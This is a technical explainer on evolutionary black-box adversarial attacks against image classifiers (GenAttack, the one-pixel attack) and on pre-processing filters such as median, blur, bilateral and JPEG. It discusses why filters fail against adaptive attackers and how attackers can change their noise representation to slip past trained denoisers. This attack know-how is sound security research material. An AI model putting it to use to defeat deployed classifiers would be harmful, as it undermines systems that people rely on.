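# Filtering out the noise of evolutionary adversarial attacks, and how such filters fare against adaptive attackers

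## Perturbations, filters and what the attacker knows

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a label such as "cat" or "stop sign". An adversarial perturbation is a change to the picture, often too small for a person to notice, that an attacker chooses to make the classifier return the wrong label. The changed picture is called an adversarial example. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) cites two 2013 papers for the phenomenon, one led by Christian Szegedy and the other by Battista Biggio. Researchers have since found the same weakness in classifiers of speech, text and malware.

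Some attackers calculate perturbations from the classifier's internals, but an evolutionary attack needs only its outputs. It keeps a population of candidate perturbations, varies them and retains those that bring the classifier closest to an error. Genetic algorithms and differential evolution both work this way. One defence that needs little computation is to filter the image before the classifier receives it. Such a filter can work very well on perturbations that the attacker built without considering it but fail once the attacker takes it into account, and much of the dispute over these defences is about that difference.

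### What counts as a small change

Write f for the classifier, x for the image and y for its correct label. To a computer a grey image is a list of numbers, one for each pixel, which run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The attacker looks for a second list d, of the same length, such that

f(x + d) ≠ y and ‖d‖ ≤ ε

Here ‖d‖ is the size of the perturbation and ε is the budget. This is the untargeted form. A targeted attack is harder, since the attacker needs one particular wrong label t, so that f(x + d) = t. Without a budget the task would be trivial, because the attacker could replace the cat with a photograph of a dog. The budget assumes that a small enough change leaves the true class the same, so the classifier's answer should not change either.

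Three measures of size dominate the literature, and Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, define them all. L0 is the number of pixels that differ, however large the differences. L2 is the ordinary Euclidean distance: square every change, add up the squares (the total energy of the perturbation) and take the root. L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel. On a grey image of 4 × 4 pixels they come out like this:

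| Perturbation | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel brighter by 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Four pixels brighter by 0.2 each | 4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| All sixteen pixels brighter by 0.05 | 16 | 0.2 | 0.05 |

The change that is smallest by L0 is the largest by the other two measures. An attacker with an L0 budget of two pixels can use only the bright speck. An attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.1 can use only the faint haze over the whole picture. The speck and the haze are quite different things for a filter to remove.

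In colour images each pixel has three numbers, and Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of the three has changed. Many papers give L∞ budgets in steps of the usual 0-to-255 brightness scale, so that 4/255 means a change of at most about 0.016 per value. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Carlini and Wagner made a standard network misclassify images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) cites attacks that change the predicted label by altering one pixel in CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 colour images in ten classes. The same paper reports a test with 349 people, nearly all of whom still recognised images when fewer than 5.61% of the pixels had changed, which is 57 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image.

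Carlini and Wagner rely on earlier work that treats these measures as reasonable approximations of how different two images look to a person, though they add that none is perfect. Carlini and colleagues consider such budgets a very limited model of real threats, but keep them because they are precise and because a defence that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions.

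### Removing, detecting, training

A filter is any step g that the defender applies to the input x before it reaches the classifier f, so the whole system computes f(g(x)). It may be a simple blur or a neural network with millions of parameters. Filtering is a pre-processing defence because it leaves the classifier unchanged.

A perfect filter would leave a clean image alone and turn x + d back into x. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (Stalder, Grewe and colleagues, 2026) bases its mathematical analysis on a similar, idealised filter that has no effect on unaltered images and shrinks any deviation from them. Real filters do neither perfectly, but the defender only needs f(g(x + d)) = y, whatever the filtered image looks like, and f(g(x)) = y for unattacked images.

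A filter should therefore be judged on both clean accuracy, the share of inputs that the system classifies correctly without an attack, and robust accuracy, the share it classifies correctly under a stated attack with a stated budget. Stalder and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with and without a bilateral filter, which smooths an image while preserving sharp edges. The filter lowered clean accuracy from 74.5% to 69.0%. It raised robust accuracy from 1.3% to 11.9% under an L2 attack, but only from 0.2% to 1.0% under an L∞ attack. Because the benefit depends on the attack, a robust accuracy figure means little unless the attack is stated.

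Removal is easy to confuse with detection, in which the system flags a suspicious input and declines to label it. Declining may be acceptable for an upload to a website, but it is much less so for a road sign in front of a moving car. Detectors also raise false alarms. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten detectors and found that, for two similar schemes, catching 70% of the attacks on CIFAR-10 meant also flagging 40% of the clean images.

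Adversarial training changes the classifier. The trainer generates perturbations against the current version of the network, adds the perturbed images to the training data with their correct labels, adjusts the network's parameters θ and repeats. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI*, write the aim as

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over allowed d of ℓ(f_θ(x + d), y) ]

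where ℓ is the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is the training that answers it. Stalder and colleagues count adversarial training among the most effective defences, but they put its cost at around nine times more computation and note that the protection is tied to the kinds of attack used in training. A filter looks attractive by comparison, because a defender can put it in front of a classifier that somebody else has trained.

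People probably confuse these three jobs partly because all three can start from the same perturbed images. A filter learns to restore them, a detector learns to flag them, and the classifier learns to label them correctly despite the noise.

### Access, scores and queries

A white-box attacker knows the model and its parameters, and can compute gradients, which give the direction in which a small change to each pixel would increase the loss. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and observe the outputs. Evolutionary attacks are black-box attacks.

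If a system returns a score for each class, an attacker can tell whether a perturbation is helping before the label changes. A drop in the score for "cat" from 0.91 to 0.88 shows that the search is going the right way. If the system returns only the label, the attacker sees "cat" both times and learns nothing. The Boundary Attack, a label-only attack from *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017), therefore starts with a perturbation so large that the classifier already gets the label wrong, then shrinks it while keeping the label wrong. Among the evolutionary attacks in the survey by Dong and colleagues, GenAttack and the One Pixel Attack rank their candidates by class probabilities, while the later SparseEvo and EvoIBA use only the top label.

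A query is one input sent to the model and the answer received. *A Survey of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Computer Vision Models* (Bhambri, Muku and colleagues, 2019) treats the number of queries as one of the attacker's resources, along with any knowledge of the model. Evolutionary attacks can use many queries. For example, a population of 50 candidates over 200 generations takes 10,000 queries for one picture if the attacker tests every candidate afresh. Operators can respond to heavy querying, and *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (2023) assumes a security system that logs queries and can throttle or cut off a user. An attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs on which the model gives the wrong answer the attacker wants, is therefore meaningful only alongside limits on the number of queries and the size of the perturbation.

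### Two attackers, one filter

An attacker with either white-box or black-box access may or may not take the filter into account. An unaware attacker builds the perturbation d against the classifier f alone, and the defender then applies the filter g to the result. An adaptive attacker builds d against the combined system f(g(·)).

The literature has no settled names for different levels of attacker knowledge. Carlini and Wagner's detection study has a "zero-knowledge" adversary, and *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) uses "gray box" for an attacker who knows the classifier but not the defence in front of it. In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) report results against "white-box" attacks that had full access to the classifier but took no account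 of the filter. They concede in a footnote that others would call these attacks oblivious.

A black-box attacker, on the other hand, can be adaptive without even knowing that a filter exists. If the queries go to the deployed system, the answers come from f(g(x + d)), and an evolutionary attack that ranks its candidates by those answers is already searching through the filter. It is unaware only if the attacker breeds the perturbation on a bare copy of the classifier and carries it over afterwards. (There is also an attacker who can tamper with the image after the filter has done its work, a case that *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) includes. No filter helps there.)

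The 4 × 4 image shows why the two attackers get such different results. Suppose g divides it into four blocks of 2 × 2 pixels and replaces every pixel with the average of its block. Suppose also that the bare classifier is most sensitive to a checkerboard, with pixels alternately 0.05 brighter and 0.05 darker. The unaware attacker picks the checkerboard. In every block two increases cancel two decreases, so g(x + d) = g(x) and the filter removes the whole perturbation. When the attacker searches with the filter in place, checkerboards don't change the output, so the search moves towards perturbations that are constant within each block, which g leaves unchanged. One of these is a uniform brightening by 0.05, which has the same L0, L2 and L∞ norms as the checkerboard.

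The filter may still have helped. Perhaps no blockwise change within the budget fools this classifier, or only a larger one does, but a test with checkerboards cannot show whether that is so. The defended system has to withstand only one perturbation per image from the unaware attacker, chosen for a different system, while an ideal adaptive attacker requires it to withstand every perturbation within the budget. Since these include the unaware attacker's perturbation, robust accuracy against the adaptive attacker can only be equal or lower.

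Liao and colleagues placed a trained denoiser, a filter that is itself a neural network, in front of an ImageNet classifier. Under attacks that changed each pixel value by at most 4/255 and did not account for the denoiser, accuracy was 14.5% without it and 75.2% with it, close to the defended system's 76.2% on clean images. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, then ran a standard gradient attack through the denoiser and classifier together, with the same 4/255 limit, and reduced accuracy to 0%. The two results are not fully comparable, because Liao and colleagues used attacks of only one or four gradient steps and the later attack may have searched more thoroughly.

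One result from Carlini and Wagner's detection study avoids this problem because they used the same attack algorithm both with and without accounting for the detector. One detector for handwritten digits caught 98.5% of the perturbations they built without regard to it. When they aimed the algorithm at the defended network, it succeeded every time, and the average perturbation grew by only 10% in L2.

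Researchers disagree about whether the unaware attacker is worth studying. Liao and colleagues argue that white-box attacks are less likely against practical systems, so defences against black-box attacks are more desirable. Athalye and Carlini answer that any serious attacker would consider that a defence might be in place, and that even a black-box attacker may know this much. Carlini and colleagues appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure when everything about it except the key is public. Whatever the defender keeps secret should be easy to replace after a leak and impossible to extract by queries. A trained filter hardly meets the first requirement, since replacing it means training another. The critics' case seems stronger. A defence should at least score well against an unaware attacker, but that score shows protection only while attackers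 do not test their perturbations on the defended system.

### The hope behind learned filters

A filter made specially for evolutionary attacks might work because these attacks build their noise by repeating particular operations many times, which may leave a regular pattern. If it does, a network that has seen enough examples could learn the pattern and subtract it. One of the denoisers of Liao and colleagues has this form. Its network computes an estimate n(z) of the noise in an input z, and the filter returns g(z) = z − n(z). The filter would be perfect if n(x + d) = d and n(x) = 0 for every clean input x and adversarial perturbation d.

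A network can learn to filter out an attack's perturbations only if the perturbations for different images, or from different runs on one image, have enough in common to distinguish them from the texture of ordinary photographs. If each perturbation depends entirely on its own image and random draws, the network has nothing general to learn.

The pattern also has to persist once the filter is in place. If the attack leaves a trace only because nothing in its fitness discourages it, the trace can disappear once candidates that carry it score badly. *Effective Universal Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks using a MOE Approach* (2021) gives some reason to expect this. Its evolutionary search included a defence's feedback in the fitness, and the detector from *Feature Squeezing* (2017) then flagged fewer than 5% of the resulting images. However, that attack evolves sequences of photo filters, whose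 changes look nothing like pixel noise, so the result is only indirect evidence about the noise that a denoiser would have to subtract.

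## How evolutionary attacks build their noise, and what traces it leaves

Dong and colleagues describe a general form of evolutionary search that selects candidates twice in each generation, both times by fitness, the number used to rank them. The first selection picks the parents, and the second picks which of the old and new candidates survive. Some attacks, such as NATTACK, evolve a probability distribution and draw their candidates from it, but the two attacks below keep an explicit population.

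The attacker decides what a candidate consists of, which may be one number for every pixel value or just the position and colour of a single pixel. If z is the numbers that evolve and D is the rule that turns them into a change to the picture, the perturbation is d = D(z). D is the attack's representation, and much of what a filter could recognise in the noise depends on it.

### GenAttack: a number for every pixel value

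GenAttack is a genetic algorithm with the plainest representation possible, in which z is the perturbation itself. Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *GenAttack*, assume a targeted attack, towards a label t, by someone who sees a score for every class. With N candidates and an L∞ budget of ε, the attack goes like this:

1. Make N copies of the image and add to every pixel value a random number between −ε and ε.
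2. Send each candidate to the classifier and compute its fitness from the scores.
3. If the classifier gives the fittest candidate the label t, stop. Otherwise carry that candidate over unchanged, a precaution known as elitism.
4. Fill each of the other N − 1 places with a child. Draw two parents at random, with better odds for fitter candidates, and take each pixel value from one parent or the other (crossover).
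5. With a small probability ρ for each value, add a further random number (mutation). Cut back any value that now exceeds the budget, and return to step 2.

The fitness of a candidate x′ is

F(x′) = log f(x′)_t − log Σ_{j≠t} f(x′)_j

where f(x′)_j is the classifier's score for class j. Alzantot and colleagues preferred this to the plain target score because it also rewards a fall in the scores of the other classes. That reason is a little odd. The scores add up to 1, so the other classes together can only fall if the target rises, and both measures put any set of candidates in the same order. The formula does change the spacing. F is the logarithm of the odds on the target, so a rise in the target score from 0.001 to 0.002 counts about as much as a rise from one third to one half. This matters in step 4, where a candidate's chance of becoming a parent is its share of the population's total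 e^(F/τ). (The constant τ sets how strongly selection favours the fittest.) At the start of a search all the target scores may be close to zero, and with the plain score at an ordinary τ the choice of parents would be almost blind.

The paper's crossover formula seems to contain a mistake. It sets the chance that a child takes a value from its first parent at F₁/(F₁ + F₂), where F is fitness. F is negative while the target has less than half of the total score, and the search ends once a candidate has more than half. Both parents' fitness values are therefore negative at crossover, so the printed formula favors the worse parent. The surrounding text refers to selection probabilities, and using the two parents' selection probabilities in place of F₁ and F₂ would favor the better parent.

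### One generation by hand

Take a grey image of 2 × 2 pixels, a budget of ε = 0.1 and three candidates. The target label is "dog", and the made-up classifier leans towards it when the top row gets brighter and the bottom row darker:

F = −3 + 10 × (d₁ + d₂ − d₃ − d₄)

Here d₁ and d₂ are the changes to the top row, and d₃ and d₄ those to the bottom row. The attacker doesn't know this formula and sees only the scores. Suppose the random start produces these candidates, with τ = 1:

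| Candidate | d₁, d₂, d₃, d₄ | Dog score | F | Chance as parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.08, −0.03, +0.05, −0.09 | 0.11 | −2.1 | 0.30 |
| B | −0.02, +0.07, −0.06, +0.04 | 0.09 | −2.3 | 0.25 |
| C | +0.01, +0.09, +0.02, −0.05 | 0.15 | −1.7 | 0.45 |

No candidate gets the label "dog", so the search continues, and C goes through unchanged. That leaves two places to fill.

The first child has C and A as parents. Each value comes from C with probability 0.45/(0.45 + 0.30), or 0.6. Suppose d₁ and d₃ come from A and the other two from C. This gives (+0.08, +0.09, +0.05, −0.05), which would score 0.21. A random mutation then lowers d₃ by 0.06, to −0.01, and the score rises to 0.33.

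The second child takes its top row from C and its bottom row from B, which gives (+0.01, +0.09, −0.06, +0.04). Mutation then adds 0.07 to d₄, raising it to 0.11, and the attack cuts it back to the budget of 0.10. This child scores 0.08, worse than any candidate before it, and will probably leave no descendants.

Two new queries have more than doubled the best score, but the winning child is far from the best possible perturbation. Its d₃ is −0.01, when −0.10 would have been better. The child won mainly because of its top row, and its d₃ was kept along with it. The attack receives one score for the whole candidate, so it can't determine which pixels raised that score. A real image has thousands of values, many of which hardly affect the classifier, so much of the final noise was presumably kept only because it appeared alongside useful changes.

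### What GenAttack costs

Each candidate requires one query per generation, so Alzantot and colleagues limited the population to six. They compared the attack with ZOO, an earlier black-box attack that estimates gradients by slightly changing single pixel values and observing the scores. A full gradient estimate takes two queries per value, or 536,406 queries for one step on a 299 × 299 colour image, so ZOO samples a few values at a time. All the targets below are undefended. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits.

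| Dataset | L∞ budget | GenAttack: success | GenAttack: median queries | ZOO: success | ZOO: median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.30 | 100% | 996 | 98% | 2,118,222 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | 96.5% | 804 | 93.3% | 2,064,798 |
| ImageNet | 0.05 | 100% | 11,081 | 18% | 2,611,456 |

With six candidates per generation, 804 queries are about 134 generations. The medians count only successful attacks, and the ImageNet row is based on 100 images. ZOO is also a weak baseline. Two gradient-estimating attacks from the same period needed 13,099 and 14,737 queries on ImageNet, and the query advantage over them is smaller, at 15% to 25%.

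On ImageNet, the plain algorithm needed 97,493 queries. Alzantot and colleagues cut this to 11,081 with two changes. First, they lowered the rate and range of mutation whenever the search stalled for 100 generations. Second, they evolved the noise on a coarser grid, apparently 96 × 96, and enlarged it smoothly to the size of the picture, so that each evolved number shifts several neighbouring pixels together. This second change also alters how the noise looks.

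### The one-pixel attack

At the opposite extreme, *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) lets the attacker change a single pixel to any colour, so L0 is 1 and the size of the change is unlimited. Each candidate is five numbers, (x, y, r, g, b), which give the pixel's position and its red, green and blue values.

The search method is differential evolution. It starts with 400 candidates, whose positions are spread evenly at random over the image and whose colours come from a bell curve around the middle of the 0-to-255 scale. A new candidate is the sum of one existing candidate and half the difference between two others:

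child = z₁ + 0.5 × (z₂ − z₃)

For example, three candidates might be

- z₁ = (10, 12, 200, 40, 90)
- z₂ = (14, 6, 250, 100, 30)
- z₃ = (8, 10, 130, 60, 70)

The child is then (13, 10, 260, 60, 70), and its red value must be reduced to 255. The paper's formula has a plus sign inside the brackets, which must be a misprint. With a plus, the same three candidates would give a pixel at (21, 20) with a red value of 390, and over the generations the children would drift towards one corner of the image and towards white. *Sparse vs Contiguous Adversarial Pixel Perturbations in Multimodal Models* (Botocan, Meier and Dolamic, 2024), which extends the attack, uses a minus sign.

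There is no crossover. Each child competes only with the candidate at the same index in the list, and the fitter one stays. A mediocre candidate in a remote part of the picture survives until its own child beats it, which keeps the population varied for longer. Fitness is the score of the target class on CIFAR-10, and on ImageNet it is the score of the true class, which the attack tries to lower. The search ends after 100 generations, or earlier if the target class's score passes 50% (CIFAR-10) or the true class's score falls below 5% (ImageNet).

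Two success rates from the paper still appear in accounts of the attack: 68.36% on CIFAR-10 and 16.04% on ImageNet. The first is the mean for three networks, whose rates ranged from 63.53% to 72.85%. It was measured on a version of the CIFAR-10 test set from Kaggle, a data competition site, that contains blurred, rotated and otherwise altered images. An image counted as a success if any of nine targeted attacks on it worked. On the original test set, using only images the networks had classified correctly, the rates were 22.60%, 35.20% and 31.40%. The ImageNet figure is for AlexNet, which classified only 57.26% of the clean images correctly. These attacks used 12,400 to 25,600 evaluations on average.

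Some of the success depends little on evolution. When Su and colleagues changed random pixels to random colours, they fooled the same three networks on 49.70%, 41.72% and 15.57% of the Kaggle images. The evolutionary search made a very large difference only on the third network. It is unclear how fair this comparison is, because the paper describes the random search as 100 tries per image but also says that both methods had 80,000 evaluations.

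More recent work has mostly made the attack faster or reduced the number of queries it needs. Morshed, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack*, reviewed 32 studies published up to February 2026 and found that differential evolution was still the most common method. They report that a variant called RISOPA runs up to 57 times faster, and that OPA4HR, which uses estimated gradients and isn't an evolutionary attack, cuts queries by about half on networks such as ResNet-50. In one medical application, blacking out a single pixel lowered a classifier's accuracy from 88% to 69%. It is hard to tell whether one-pixel attacks succeed more often now than in 2017, because the studies use different datasets, networks and tests. Nearly all of them attack convolutional networks, often on small images, and the review found almost no standardised results for vision transformers,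 the design behind many current image models.

### Evolutionary noise beside gradient noise

A one-pixel attack leaves an obvious trace, a speck of the wrong colour. It is less obvious whether dense evolutionary noise has any pattern. The most direct evidence comes from *Empirical Perturbation Analysis of Two Adversarial Attacks* (Chitic, Topal and Leprévost, 2022), which compared an evolutionary algorithm with the basic iterative method (BIM), a white-box attack that follows the gradient, on ten ImageNet networks. Both attacks could change each pixel value by at most 8/255.

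BIM took five steps, each moving every pixel value up or down by 2/255 depending on the sign of the gradient. The evolutionary algorithm started from identical copies of the image and mutated and recombined them for up to 103,000 generations, using the network's score for the target class as fitness. Chitic and colleagues kept an image only if that score was at least 0.999. In 1,000 runs each, BIM reached that score 549 times and the evolutionary algorithm 716 times. Both succeeded with the same picture and network in 437 cases, which gave two matched sets of 437 images.

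BIM altered every pixel, mostly by small amounts, and its changes followed a bell-shaped distribution. The evolutionary algorithm's changes were spread much more evenly over the permitted range, but on average it left 9.3% of the values, about 14,000 per image, unchanged. This contrast comes partly from how the two attacks take their steps. BIM moved each value up or down by exactly 2/255 five times, and five such moves can't normally add up to zero. The evolutionary algorithm began with unaltered copies of the image, so a value stayed the same unless a surviving mutation changed it. GenAttack adds random noise to every value before its search begins, so it should leave hardly any value unchanged.

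Chitic and colleagues then looked at the frequencies in the noise, meaning how quickly it varies across the image. A haze that brightens half the picture is low-frequency noise, and a checkerboard of single pixels is high-frequency noise. BIM's noise was mainly low-frequency. The evolutionary noise was close to white noise, in which all frequencies are about equally strong and the change to one pixel doesn't help predict the change to its neighbour.

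Chitic and colleagues also removed one band of frequencies at a time from the finished images. For both attacks, the low frequencies contributed most to the wrong answer. But the evolutionary images usually returned to their original class when a band was missing, while the BIM images kept the target class as long as the lower bands remained. The researchers show typical examples rather than counts, so the strength of this evidence is hard to judge.

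White noise should be easy to filter, because photographs have most of their content in the low frequencies and the noise stands out in the high ones. But changes to neighbouring pixels are unrelated in white noise, so there is no recurring shape for a network to memorise and subtract. A denoiser can still estimate the noise, but only from knowledge of what photographs look like, by treating whatever doesn't fit as noise. Such a denoiser would gain little from being trained on evolutionary attacks in particular.

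The behaviour of small regions also differed. Chitic and colleagues pasted single squares of an attacked image into the clean original, from 16 × 16 up to 112 × 112 pixels. With either attack almost every square raised the target score a little, usually more with BIM, and no single square changed the label to the target. Next they cut the whole attacked image into squares and shuffled them. With four squares of 112 × 112, the networks labelled the shuffled pictures as follows:

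| Shuffled image | Original class | Target class | Some other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.4% | 0.0% | 11.6% |
| Evolutionary | 62.3% | 4.5% | 33.2% |
| BIM | 22.3% | 41.8% | 35.9% |

BIM noise evidently contains pieces that push the classifier toward the target class wherever they are placed. Evolutionary noise depends much more on the position of each pixel, and after shuffling, most of the pictures returned to their original class.

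Neither kind of noise worked well on networks other than the one attacked. Those networks gave the target label to none of the evolutionary images and 5.4% of the BIM images. They gave a label that was neither the original nor the target to 5.5% of the evolutionary images and 3.2% of the BIM images. In the example that Chitic and colleagues present as typical, even tripling the strength of the evolutionary noise didn't fool the other networks, but strengthening the BIM noise eventually did.

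The two attacks changed the picture in very different ways but had quite similar effects inside the attacked network. Chitic and colleagues examined the layer just before the output and measured what share of the units that count in favour of the target class had become more active. In ResNet-50, the share was 75% for the evolutionary images and 73% for BIM.

The threshold of 0.999 made the evolutionary algorithm run long after the label had changed, so an attack that stops at the first success, as GenAttack does, may leave different noise. More importantly, a trained denoiser depends on the noise being similar from image to image, and Chitic and colleagues didn't test that. They tested whether noise made for one network fools another. The even spread of sizes and the white spectrum suggest that the noise has common statistics, but they aren't evidence of a common shape.

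### How one pixel spreads through a network

For the one-pixel attack, Vargas and Su (2019), in *Understanding the One-pixel Attack*, looked for the trace inside the network. Each layer of a convolutional network produces a set of feature maps, grids of numbers that record how strongly some feature appears at each place. Vargas and Su ran the original and the attacked image through the same network and subtracted one set of maps from the other. At each position in layer i they kept the largest difference:

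PM_i = max over k of (FM_{i,k} − FM_{i,k}^adv)

where k runs over the feature maps of the layer. They call the result a propagation map. A second version takes the average over k instead of the maximum.

On ResNet, a deep network trained on CIFAR-10, the disturbance from a successful attack started as a small spot and widened from layer to layer. In one example it strongly affected more than a quarter of the last layer's map. But many failed attacks spread in the same way. In one of them, the changed pixel lowered the network's confidence only from 100% to 99%, but the disturbance was strong in the last layer. The average differences for 318 successful attacks looked much the same as those for 682 failed ones, though the pixels changed in failed attacks tended to lie further from the centre of the image.

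So the maps don't give a defender a signature of a working attack. They also require the clean original for comparison, which a defender doesn't have. They do suggest that a one-pixel perturbation is easiest to remove from the image itself, before the first layer spreads it.

Vargas and Su also moved successful perturbations to other places. They kept the colour change and applied it to a neighbouring pixel or to one chosen at random:

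| Share of attacks that still worked | LeNet | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring pixel | 33.1% | 31.3% |
| Random pixel | 4.9% | 3.1% |

About a third of the attacks still worked when moved to an adjacent pixel, without any new search. The weak point is therefore a small area more than an exact pixel. Vargas and Su attribute this to convolutional layers processing neighbouring pixels together. An attacker who found one position blocked would have a reasonable chance of succeeding at a nearby one.

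### Traces of the search and traces of the representation

A filter could pick up on several things in this noise, and it matters for the defender where each of them comes from.

Some traces come from the search. Selection acts on whole candidates, so a successful perturbation carries random residue, like d₃ in the worked example, that contributes little or nothing. The changes are also uneven in size, because the algorithm never adjusts each pixel separately to the amount it needs. Any attack that relies on random variation and a single score is likely to leave some residue. After a success, the attacker can reduce it by resetting groups of values to zero and keeping each reset that leaves the wrong label in place, or by adding to the fitness function a penalty for large changes. Both methods require more queries. Alzantot and colleagues note that AutoZOOM, one of the gradient-estimating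 attacks in their comparison, has a clean-up stage that reduces the distortion and takes considerably more queries.

Other traces come from the representation D, and these are usually easier to see:

| What evolves | How many numbers | What appears in the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Every value of a 224 × 224 colour image | 150,528 | Fine speckle over the whole image |
| A 96 × 96 colour grid, enlarged | 27,648 | Soft blotches, mostly low-frequency |
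| One pixel | 5 | One speck |
| Sixteen separate pixels | 80 | Sixteen scattered specks |
| A 4 × 4 patch | 50 | One small block |

The noise that Chitic and colleagues found is white partly because of how the attack represents it. The search makes the values random, but neighbouring pixels are unrelated only because each has its own number. If the same random numbers were placed on a coarse grid and the grid were smoothly enlarged, neighbouring pixels would change together and the noise would no longer be white.

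Botocan and colleagues provide probably the clearest demonstration that such traces depend on the representation. They ran several versions of a differential evolution search, each with 300 candidates and 100 generations, keeping the fitness function and update rule the same and changing only how the program read the evolving numbers. In the scattered version, every pixel had its own coordinates. In the others, the program stored the coordinates of one pixel and placed the rest next to it in a row, a column, a diagonal or a square patch. A network trained to repair isolated specks, as several defences against one-pixel attacks are, would find no isolated pixels in a solid 4 × 4 block.

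The evolutionary loop handles z and a list of scores, and the attack uses D only to build the image it sends to the classifier. An attacker can therefore replace D and change almost nothing else in the program, so representation traces can change quickly. A filter trained on examples of the old D(z) may then face perturbations that lie entirely outside its training data.

Changing the representation may make the attack less successful, but the effect varies by model. Botocan and colleagues attacked several multimodal models, which match pictures with captions, using up to sixteen pixels and 30,000 queries. With a target label and sixteen pixels, scattered specks worked on 68% of the images for the model CLIP, while a patch worked on only 50%. On AltCLIP the patch was slightly ahead. On ALIGN the patch was clearly best, at 74%, and it reached 99% when any wrong label would do. Random patches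 reached 85% under that looser goal, so on ALIGN the shape seems to have contributed more than the evolution. On ResNet-50, a conventional classifier, no version succeeded on more than 45% of the images with a target label, and success rates varied less between shapes.

On large images, an attacker may have reason to use coarse noise instead of fine speckle even when there is no filter. Building the noise on a coarse grid was one of two changes that together cut the number of queries GenAttack needed on ImageNet by a factor of about nine, and the attack still succeeded on every image. The coarse noise is also smoother, so its frequencies are closer to those of ordinary photographs, which would probably make it harder for a blur or a denoiser to separate from the picture.

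## Fixed filters: median, blur, JPEG and coarser colour

The standard filters for removing specks and grain from photographs are much older than attacks on classifiers. They follow fixed rules and need no training or examples of an attack. Each relies on some difference between the noise and the photograph, so a filter that removes one kind of perturbation may leave another untouched.

### Median and Gaussian blur

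A median filter replaces every pixel with the median of a small window around it, often 3 × 3. For example, a window might have the rows 98, 100, 101; 99, 255, 102; and 100, 97, 103. Sorted, the values are 97, 98, 99, 100, 100, 101, 102, 103 and 255, so the filter replaces the bright centre pixel with the median, 100. It would do the same if the centre were 180. If the centre instead has an ordinary value of 100 and noise raises all nine values by 8, the median rises from 100 to 108, so the filter does not remove the noise.

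In a 3 × 3 window, at least five pixels must be altered to push the median outside the range of the rest. Among the shapes that Botocan and colleagues tried, a row, column or diagonal one pixel thick never puts more than three altered pixels into a window, so the filter removes it. A solid 4 × 4 block loses only its four corners. One entrant in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) recommends the median against strong random salt-and-pepper noise, meaning isolated black and white pixels, which the output of the one-pixel attack closely resembles.

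A median filter removes sparse noise almost regardless of its strength. How much dense noise it removes depends on whether neighbouring pixels change in the same way. The filter leaves a uniform brightening intact, but if every pixel moves up or down independently, the changes partly cancel. When these independent changes are spread evenly over the permitted range, as evolutionary noise roughly is, a 3 × 3 median on a flat area reduces the noise to about half its typical size.

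Gaussian blur takes a weighted average, and the weight of a pixel a columns and b rows from the centre is

G(a, b) = (1 / 2πσ²) · exp(−(a² + b²) / 2σ²)

where σ sets how far the blur reaches. A common 3 × 3 version gives the centre a weight of 4/16, its four direct neighbours 2/16 each and the corners 1/16 each. In the window above, it lowers the speck from 255 to 139. It also raises the pixels beside the speck by about 19 and the diagonal ones by about 10, so the speck has spread out without going away. Blur does better on independent speckle, of which this version leaves a little over a third, but it has no effect on a uniform haze. It also softens the edges in the photograph.

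### The bilateral filter

The bilateral filter tries to avoid that damage with a second weight. For pixel p with neighbours q it computes

g(x)_p = (1/W_p) · Σ_q exp(−‖p − q‖² / 2σ_s²) · exp(−(x_p − x_q)² / 2σ_r²) · x_q

The first weight falls with distance in the picture, as in an ordinary blur. The second falls with the difference in brightness, so pixels on the far side of an edge contribute little. Dividing by W_p, the sum of the products of the two weights, makes the result a weighted average.

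This works well on faint speckle, because the altered pixels still resemble their neighbours, but it is nearly useless on a strong speck. With σ_r = 30, the neighbours of the pixel at 255 all differ from it by more than 150, so the second weight for each is less than three millionths and the speck stays at 255. The formula is meant to preserve sharp edges, and it treats an isolated pixel as a tiny object with very sharp edges.

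### JPEG compression

JPEG is a file format, but a defender can compress an image and decompress it again as a filter. Shaham, Garritano and colleagues (2018), in *Defending against Adversarial Images using Basis Functions Transformations*, break the process into five steps:

1. Convert red, green and blue into one channel for brightness and two for colour.
2. Lower the resolution of the two colour channels.
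3. Cut each channel into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and apply the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the 64 values as amounts of 64 wave patterns, from a flat tone to a very fine ripple.
4. Divide each amount by its own constant and round to the nearest whole number.
5. Pack the numbers into a file without further loss.

Steps 2 and 4 discard information. The constants in step 4 are generally larger for fine patterns, so many of the amounts for those patterns become zero. A lower quality setting raises all the constants.

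Suppose every pixel in a grey block has the value 128, and an attacker raises the one in the fourth row and fourth column to 255. The transform spreads this change across the patterns, and none of them receives more than about 31. At quality 20, the smallest constant in the standard brightness table is 25 and most are far larger, so 61 of the 64 amounts round to zero. The decoded block contains a soft blotch instead of the speck, with its four brightest pixels at 146 and its darkest at about 118.

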